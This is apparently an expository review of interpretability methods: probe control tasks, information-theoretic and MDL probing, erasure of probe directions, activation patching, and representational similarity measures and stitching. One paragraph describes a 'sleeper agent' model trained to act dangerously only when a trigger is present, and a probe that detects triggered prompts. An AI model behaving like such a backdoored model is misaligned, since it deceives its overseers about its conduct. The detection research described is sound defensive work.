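High held-out accuracy can still reflect what the probe itself has learned. A probe for part of speech, for example, might memorise that "table" is usually a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept that tag for every occurrence of the word, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

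They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 tags:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its extra capacity went mostly into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced memorising and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reduce memorising consistently.

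Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that the control task does not measure the probe alone. They compared two ordinary probes with a prompting method, which trains a set of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the label. They then repeated everything on a GPT-2 with random weights:

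| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control task, trained | Selectivity, trained | Part of speech, untrained | Control task, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained model, but it seems to learn the least by itself, because on the untrained model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). Control accuracy also fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on how easily the word can be identified from the representation, as well as on the probe's capacity.

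Selectivity is therefore most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations. When comparing layers or models, it is better to report task accuracy and control accuracy separately, since a difference in selectivity may come entirely from the control task. A control task also needs inputs with elements that recur, as words do. If every prompt in a dataset is unique and gets its own random label, held-out control accuracy is at chance however much the probe has memorised. The random labels should then be assigned to recurring elements such as templates or topics.

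### Information and effort

Hewitt and Liang's preference for restrained probes has a principled opponent. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is what remains once the representation is known. A probe's average log loss is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so Pimentel and colleagues argue for using it, however complex it is.

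They also point out that a network's activations cannot contain more information about the label than the sentence does, because the network computes them from the sentence. If every input produces a different activation vector, the activations contain just as much information as the sentence. Two layers that both keep all inputs distinct therefore have the same mutual information with the label, so this measure cannot be used to distinguish them. Most comparisons between representations are about how easily a later layer could extract the label, which is a reason to keep the probe simple.

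Pimentel and colleagues replace the control task with a control function, which reduces the representation to less information, such as the identity of the word. The gain is the information in the full representation minus the information in the reduced one. For part of speech, BERT beat this word-only baseline in five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it beat the baseline in all eleven, but by at most 12%. Words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so high accuracy on that task is weak evidence that a model represents context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) gives the error in the estimated gain as the difference between how far each of the two probes falls short of the best possible predictions. The estimate is therefore reliable only if both probes fit about equally well.

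Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure the effort needed to learn a property from a model's activations. In their setup, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use that probe to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The codelength is the total number of bits sent, and it is short if a probe can learn the property accurately from few examples.

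For the first contextual layer of ELMo, encoding the real tags took 96 kilobits and encoding the control tags took 515, or about 0.10 and 0.54 bits per word. In the word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task (96.3% against 93.7%), but the control tags took 302 kilobits to encode, against 173 for the real tags. An embedding identifies the word, so a probe can memorise each word's random tag, but only after seeing many examples. A second way of computing codelength, which includes the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. Across ten probe designs on the embedding layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the control task never had the shorter codelength. Codelength grows with the number of labels, so only codelengths for the same dataset are comparable.

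### More baselines

Probing an untrained network shows how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the architecture and the input, but the result depends on which weights are random. When Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2's weights, the accuracy of a linear probe for part of speech fell by 51 percentage points. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%.

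Features of the input alone can be a stronger baseline. For labelling phrases, Voita and Titov's probes reached 75.9% on word embeddings, 77.6% after random layers and 86.4% after trained ones, so training the upper layers added about 9 points. Simpler cues are also worth testing as baselines, such as the length of the prompt, its last word or the number of times each token occurs. One of Jiang's tasks is to track how deeply brackets are nested. The depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that merely encodes token counts.

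Testing on a different distribution shows whether a probe depends on such cues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). The model was a "sleeper agent", trained to behave dangerously only when its prompt contained a trigger. The researchers took its activations for the answer "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted those for "no". The projection onto the resulting direction was higher for a triggered prompt than for an ordinary one over 99% of the time, although the direction came from prompts without the trigger. The direction is useful for detecting triggered prompts, but MacDiarmid and colleagues think it works because triggered activations are so far from the others that many directions separate them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the direction represents danger, and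 random directions would be an informative baseline.

The best baseline for testing whether training has removed something is a network that never learned it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies seven unlearning methods to a ten-class image classifier. Several of them reduce the classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but newly trained probes still recognise that class well. After one method, SCRUB, the probe identifies 46% of the forgotten images, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. A probe on a network retrained without that class scores about the same, so the 46% is no evidence that SCRUB left anything behind.

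### Deleting the probe's direction

None of these baselines shows whether the network uses the property. The common next step is to delete the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Deleting the probe's direction does not test whether the model needs the property, although researchers take a large drop in the model's performance as proof that it does and no drop as proof that it does not. Jiang shows this with a two-unit example. Suppose a binary variable y appears twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second unit. The model's performance collapses if later layers use the first copy and does not change if they use the second. In both cases y is still available, so the experiment never tests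 the model without it.

This is the normal outcome because probe weights and mean differences point in different directions. Deleting w removes only the part of the mean difference that lies along w. In the example with variances 100 and 1, this leaves a vector 70% as long as the mean difference.

The check is to train a new probe on the altered activations. Jiang did this for five kinds of network, including transformers and Mamba, on three tasks (parity, bracket depth and the combined effect of a series of permutations), with four random seeds for each combination. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. For bracket depth in a transformer it was 1.000 before and after, and for parity in Mamba it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Deleting one direction lowered the models' own accuracy by close to a third on bracket depth, but by at most 4.9% on the other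 two tasks. An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for two parity models, so the effect on parity may be larger than the main text indicates.

Jiang also disregards any single-direction result where the probe's direction has less than three times the variance of a random one. A probe's direction can have low variance because converting its weights from standardised units back to the original ones divides each weight by that unit's standard deviation, which favours units that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba, the parity direction had no more variance than a random direction, so deleting it removed almost nothing.

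Refitting a probe is equally useful after unlearning. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that four unlearning methods changed a language model's output but left a trace of the memorised text that probes could still detect. After fine-tuning, refitting also shows whether information was lost or is only encoded differently. If the old probe fails on the new model but a refitted one works, the model still encodes the property, but in different coordinates.

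### Erasing until no linear probe works

Refitting also suggests a stronger intervention, which is to delete the new probe's direction as well and continue until no linear probe beats chance. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined it with a test of the model's behaviour. They erased six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word, which it did 94% of the time beforehand. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the layer's 768 dimensions:

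| Property | Probe accuracy | Largest class | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
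| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the model. For example, probes read phrase boundaries well, yet erasing this information did not harm the model's performance. The study covered only six properties, so a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and the individual cases are better evidence than the correlation. The model may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

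In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered fully for four properties and almost fully for fine part of speech (to 93%), but only to 74% for grammatical relations. Erasing grammatical relations had therefore destroyed other information too, as one would expect after removing 738 of 768 dimensions.

Jiang applied repeated erasure to two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on parity and bracket depth. The losses below are shares of the model's accuracy above chance:

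| Model and task | Loss after erasure | Loss after random removal | Probe accuracy left | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, parity | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Mamba, parity | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Pythia, bracket depth | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Mamba, bracket depth | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

Erasing the parity information removed most of the models' ability on parity, while erasing random subspaces of equal size reduced it by less than 0.03. Deleting single directions had suggested that these models hardly depended on that information. The erasure was incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned models reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions. Results also varied greatly between seeds.

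The parity result is less surprising than the contrast with random subspaces suggests. Parity is the answer the model has to output, and in Mamba it was erased from one of the last two layers. Only a normalisation step and the output layer follow the last layer, so the model has little opportunity to recover an answer that linear probes can barely read. Erasing an intermediate variable from a middle layer would be a more demanding test of whether the model uses that variable.

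Jiang also compared the layer where a probe reads a property most accurately with the layer where deleting a single probe direction does the most damage. For bracket depth, the two layers differed in Pythia-160M (11 and 7), Mamba-130M (23 and 19) and Pythia-410M (22 and 9). Deletion at layer 7 of Pythia-160M caused a drop of 30 percentage points. But probe accuracy is nearly flat over many layers. Jiang's rule for near-ties picks the shallowest layer within half a point of the best, and in Pythia-160M that layer falls between 6 and 10 depending on the seed. The comparison also deletes only one direction at a time, so it shows where the model is fragile rather than where it needs the information.

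### Erasing with fewer directions

Repeated erasure removes far more directions than necessary. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the BERT experiments with two alternatives. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class. LEACE also works from the labels and comes with a proof that it removes all linear information. The table gives word prediction after each intervention, with the result of removing equally many random directions in brackets:

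| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated probe directions | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated probe directions, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones in two of three cases, so those results are not evidence about grammar. Mean projection removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing them always did more damage than removing random ones. Newly trained probes did about as badly after mean projection as after repeated erasure. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the correct labels, word prediction returned to about 97%.

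A short argument explains why the class means are enough:

1. Suppose an intervention has given every class the same mean activation μ.
2. The usual losses for training probes are convex in the scores Wh + b. For each class, the average loss is therefore at least the loss at the average score, which is Wμ + b.
3. That score is the same for every class. A probe that ignores h and always outputs it does at least as well.

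So no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. In the two-copy example, the mean difference points along (1, 1), and deleting that one direction removes both copies of y. The hundreds of directions that repeated erasure needs therefore don't measure how many dimensions a property occupies. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes little compute. Outliers can distort a mean, so this calculation should also leave out first tokens.

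If a refitted probe succeeds, the property is still decodable, but the intervention did not necessarily miss the model's own encoding of it. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if an intervention removes exactly the direction that encodes number, a new probe can infer number from the verb. Removing that cue as well would erase the verb's identity, which the model needs for other reasons.

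They break the correlation by combining the grammatical-number component of one activation with the remainder of another, then measure how much each part determines whether the model's next word is singular or plural. By this measure, a single direction found by LEACE contained much of the information about verb number in English. Changing activations along this direction also changed whether two language models produced singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

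### Success by a dormant route

Instead of deleting a component, researchers can replace it with its value from another input, which is called activation patching. If the output changes to match the other input, they conclude that the model uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units:

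1. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, so it equals x.
2. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always 0. Only the third transmits x.
3. Take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit, and patch it from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
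4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the real signal.

The patch works because the first unit varies with the input and the second can change the output, although neither does both. In this network, which direction counts as "real" is partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer can swap their roles. In a transformer, the dormant route can lie in a different component from the one the model normally uses.

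Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences that the model has to complete with a name. For example, Mary and John go shopping, John hands something to someone, and the model should name Mary. They used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP layer that encodes the order of the two names. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. But patching the entire MLP layer increased the preference by 8%, although a whole layer should matter at least as much as one of its directions. They then split the direction into a part that the MLP's output weights remove and a part that they pass on. Patching only the second part reduced the preference by 13.5%, so most of the original effect depended on variation that the model normally discards. Anyone who patches a direction in an MLP can run both checks. In the residual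 stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely, patching a single direction reduced the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it.

### Nonlinear encoding

Linear erasure does not remove nonlinear information. Suppose a unit is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1, equally often, for the other. Both classes have a mean of 0, so a linear probe does no better than a constant guess and linear erasure has nothing to remove. But the next layer can separate the classes perfectly with two ordinary hidden units, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values with their sign reversed.

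One of Jiang's networks may contain such a code. In a four-layer Mamba trained on parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer lowered a newly trained probe's score to 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the model still solved the task. No later layer could have supplied the answer, so it was presumably still in the altered activations, in a form the probe could not read.

Jiang also trained probes with a hidden layer on the original activations. They gained at most 0.75 percentage points over linear probes at the layers that mattered most, but about 6 points in an early Mamba layer. This suggests that the late layers had little information that only a nonlinear probe could read. The result doesn't show what such a probe could recover after the linear code is erased.

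Erasing nonlinear information is an unsolved problem. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues extended erasure to one family of nonlinear classifiers and found that the protection did not carry over to others. Guerner and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that removing a nonlinear code by linear means may require deleting extra dimensions that also encode other things. A model that still works after linear erasure may not need the property, or may be reading it nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe trained on the erased activations, with a control task to limit memorising, can detect some of these cases, but if it fails, another kind of probe might still be able to read the property.

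## Where the measures disagree, and how they are tested

A researcher can compute all four baseline measures correctly on the same activations and get opposite answers. Take a layer with two units and four large groups of inputs, whose activations are (10, 1), (−10, 1), (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The label to decode is the sign of unit 2. Now change the activations in one of three ways: delete unit 2 by setting it to zero, stretch it tenfold, or rotate everything by 90 degrees, which moves (10, 1) to (−1, 10). Comparing the new activations with the originals gives:

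| Measure | Unit 2 deleted | Unit 2 stretched tenfold | Rotated by 90 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity, old and new activation | 0.995 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Subspace, both dimensions | Plane shrinks to a line | Same plane | Same plane |
| Subspace, main axis only | 0 degrees | Undefined | 90 degrees |
| Linear CKA | 0.99995 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Old probe | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Refitted probe | 50% | 100% | 100% |

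Deleting unit 2 removes the information about the label, because inputs with opposite labels now have identical activations. Cosine similarity and CKA hardly change, because both give more weight to directions with large variance, and unit 2 has only 1% of unit 1's variance. Cosine similarity falls below 1 by about half this ratio, or 0.005. CKA uses squared variances, so it falls below 1 by about half the ratio's square, or 0.00005.

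Stretching unit 2 is an invertible linear map, so it doesn't change the spanned plane or the predictions of a probe refitted without a weight penalty, but it can change CKA and cosine similarity. The main axis is undefined after the stretch because both units have the same variance.

Rotation changes only the results that depend on the coordinates, which are cosine similarity, the main axis and the old probe.

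CKA and the probe disagree because CKA is, as noted earlier, the average agreement between heavily penalised probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that without the penalty, the same average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation for layers of equal width. Penalties in between give scores in between. In the example, where the units have variances of 100 and 1, the normalised agreement is:

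| Penalty | Unit 2 deleted | Unit 2 stretched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.9998 | 0.72 |
| Very large (CKA) | 0.99995 | 0.71 |

Choosing between CCA and CKA therefore means deciding how small a component can be and still count. Geometry alone can't settle that.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, propose to settle disagreements between measures by looking at what the networks can do. A measure should be sensitive, meaning it responds to changes that affect function, and specific, meaning it ignores changes that don't.

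The first test, of specificity, used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so the seed mattered more than depth. CKA did better: layer 7 was closer to the other model's layer 7 than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Under Procrustes distance, layers of the same model had to be four or five apart before depth mattered more than the seed.

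To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two seeds. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing gives 50%:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
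| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not register a change until only about 23 of the 768 components were left, by which point the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The test mixes sensitivity with specificity, because a measure that reacts strongly to a change of random seed must also change more before the deletion counts as detected. PWCCA still detected the deletion earliest.

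Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a score:

1. Collect a set of representations that vary in some respect, such as all 12 layers of ten BERT models with different seeds.
2. Measure how well each one performs some function, such as supporting a probe, and take the best as the reference.
3. For every representation, record its distance from the reference and the difference in performance.
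4. Report the rank correlation between the distances and the differences.

The reference is the best performer because poor networks may be far from one another as well as from good ones, which would weaken the correlation. These are the results for language models:

| What varies | Function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed, layer | Probe for question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
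| Seed, layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed, deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on a test of antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on a test of numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

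The fourth row, which compares 100 copies of BERT that differ only in their fine-tuning seed, complicates the specificity test. The copies perform similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on the shortcut sentences ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed on ordinary sentences predicted part of this variation, so some of the sensitivity to random seeds that at first looked like a fault reflects real differences in how the models behave.

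No measure is of much use in the last two rows. Ding and colleagues present these rows as a challenge for future measures, and suggest that accuracy may simply vary less there than on the shortcut sentences.

### Procrustes distance as a further baseline

Procrustes distance was never the worst of the three measures in any row of that table, so it makes a sensible fifth baseline. For centred representation matrices X and Y, each scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1, the squared distance is

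2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. It ranges from 0 to 2. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, which is why large components dominate CKA more than they dominate Procrustes distance.

In the four-group example, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.01 after deletion, 0.45 after stretching and 0 after rotation. It is far more sensitive to the deletion than CKA is, but the deletion, which removes the label, still produces a much smaller distance than the harmless stretch.

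Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the predictions of regularised linear probes. The reverse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio, so Procrustes distance is the stricter comparison.

Procrustes distance has only a narrow lead on average. Its mean correlation across the six rows is 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, and on image classifiers CKA was slightly ahead (0.307 against 0.303). Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that Procrustes distance matched corresponding layers of separately trained ResNet-18 image classifiers only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for CKA. Their formula centres the activations but doesn't scale them to equal size, so part of the distance may reflect differences in activation size between layers.

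### A benchmark of 24 measures

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. In two of their six tests, they compare similarity scores with differences in the models' predictions. They train ten models that differ only in their random seed, then correlate the similarity of each of the 45 pairs with the pair's difference in accuracy or in predicted probabilities.

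The other four tests rely on how the models were built. Three of them use groups of five models. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial shortcut predicts the label, or how heavily the training inputs are altered. A measure passes if it rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. The fourth test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

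The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, followed by ResNet-18 on photographs. Neighbour overlap here is the number of shared neighbours divided by all neighbours in either list. Randomised labels, shortcuts and altered inputs use the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation, and the other rows use rank correlations:

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap |
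| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Randomised labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
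| Layer distance | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure did well everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Neighbour overlap ranked first for vision, and Procrustes distance was always in the top half. CKA is therefore a reasonable default for language models, although the benchmark has only three language architectures, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. It also uses only the last hidden layer in every test except the layer test.

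Rescaling the activations can greatly change the results of Procrustes distance. The benchmark includes a version that keeps their original size. On BERT models with randomised labels, this version scored 0.86, up from 0.49 for the usual one. On the graph network GraphSAGE, keeping the original size lowered the measure's correlation with differences in predicted probabilities from 0.63 to −0.18.

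Small differences in these scores mean little, because the 45 pairs come from only ten models and so are not independent. The chance level of the precision-recall score is the share of pairs that belong to the same group. With five models per group, it is 0.44 for two groups and 0.17 for five. A score of 0.43 would therefore be no better than chance with two groups but well above it with five.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in both kinds of test. Two models can make different predictions because their final classifiers differ, even if their representations do not. Training two groups of models differently also doesn't guarantee that they learn different things, although the researchers checked the models' accuracy to confirm that they behaved as intended. Researchers still use the benchmark to test new measures. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), for example, uses it for measures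 that compare whole networks instead of single layers.

### Separating model families

Two studies by one team rank measures by how well they separate families of image models. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, sorted 35 models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. They scored each measure by d′, the gap between average similarity within and between families in standard deviations. The later study by Wu and colleagues used the same 35 models and added CKA and two forms of CCA, so it is not an independent replication. It gives these values:

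| Measure | Freedom in matching two networks | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA | None fitted | 3.95 |
| CKA | None fitted | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Pairs individual units, possibly in fractions | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Any rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | Any linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Any linear map on both sides | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Any linear map on both sides, after dropping small components | 1.02 |

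The more freely a measure can match two networks, the worse it separates the families. The exact ranking of the measures depends partly on the statistic used. In *Measuring the Measures*, soft matching was clearly ahead of Procrustes on d′ (3.59 against 3.03), but the two were almost tied on the probability that a pair of networks from the same family scores higher than a pair from different families (0.899 against 0.898).

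This ranking assumes that families ought to cluster, which Wu and colleagues describe as a human intuition. Their later results give a reason to doubt this assumption. When they combined all the measures and grouped the models by the result, self-supervised models formed one cluster regardless of architecture. Self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. If this resemblance is real, a measure that correctly detects it will get a lower score. Linear regression may also score badly because the families encode much of the same linearly decodable information, which would not be a flaw in the measure.

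A simulation avoids this problem because the correct answer is known. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. It then generated artificial judgments from one model at a time and refitted all 20 to see which predicted them best. Even with millions of judgments, the model that had generated the data was the best predictor less than 80% of the time. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method works, but with a linear map that has many free weights, the wrong model often predicts best. The study compares models with behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence against flexible matching.

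### Probe accuracy as both baseline and judge

In half of the rows in their results, Ding and colleagues score a measure by how well it correlates with differences in a probe's accuracy. When that probe is also a baseline, its correlation is perfect, and a geometric measure can at best tie with it. Such a test can rank CKA against Procrustes distance, but it can't show that either is better than the probe.

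How a measure is judged also depends on which label the probe predicts. In the four-group example, CKA looks insensitive because its score barely changes when unit 2 is deleted. If the label were the sign of unit 1, deleting unit 2 would not affect the probe, and CKA's near-perfect score would look correct. Equal probe accuracy can also hide differences, since two probes can each be right 80% of the time but on different inputs.

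Ding and colleagues object to defining dissimilarity directly as a difference in function, because a small set of probes may miss differences that matter. They point out that representations with similar probe accuracy often differ in how well their models handle unusual inputs. Performance on unusual inputs is a better test because it doesn't involve a probe, but the measures also predict it least well.

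Testing similarity measures against function would be imperfect even if function could be measured perfectly. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and shows that networks with identical outputs can have almost any hidden geometry. In one solution, the hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. A measure that gives a large difference between two networks with the same outputs but very different hidden geometry is correct about the representations, but it would score poorly on a functional benchmark.

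The geometry becomes unique, up to rotation, if training also keeps the weights as small as possible. Robustness to weight noise likewise forces the geometry to reflect the task, but robustness to input noise does not. Function and geometry may therefore agree more often in trained networks than the elephant example suggests.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, the probability of similar accuracy approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1, but accuracy was often similar even when representational similarity was low. This is compatible with the linear-network result that identical representations can support different functions, because two networks can apply different output weights to the same hidden layer.

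### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) connects the early layers of one trained network (the sender) to the later layers of another (the receiver) through a new linear layer, and trains only that layer. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network minus the receiver's original error.

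In the four-group example, a receiver that reads the sign of unit 2 would have no penalty with the stretched or rotated activations but could only guess with the deleted version, so stitching agrees with the refitted probe in all three cases. Stitching is also more useful than a probe in early layers, where many properties are not yet linearly decodable, because the receiver's remaining layers do the nonlinear processing.

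A penalty of 3 percentage points means that using the other network's early layers lowers accuracy by that amount. Useless units lower CKA but don't affect the penalty, because the new layer can ignore them. The penalty can also show which representation is better. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000, whereas CKA could only have shown that the two differ.

Bansal and colleagues stitched image classifiers together by connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer. Stitching networks trained from different seeds added at most 3% error at any layer. Stitching a self-supervised and a supervised classifier also added at most 3%, although their CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 across layers. When the early layers came from an untrained network, stitching added much more error, especially at later layers, so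 the linear layer alone could not explain the low error between trained networks. They conclude that successful networks of the same architecture learn essentially equivalent representations.

High accuracy after stitching does not establish that two networks represent similar information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network on plain patches of colour and stitched it into another trained on grey handwritten digits. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits. They also replaced the sender with random vectors grouped into one cluster per class. When they stitched these vectors into an ImageNet classifier before its third block of layers, accuracy was 97%, compared with 76% for the intact classifier on photographs. When they stitched them in before the first or second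 block, accuracy was below 5%.

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, and they found that accuracy fell when they made the random clusters overlap. If so, a stitch trained on labels is much like a probe whose final layers come from another network. It shows that the sender separates the classes, but not which features of the input the sender uses. A stitch may also fail because training did not find a good linear map, even if one exists.

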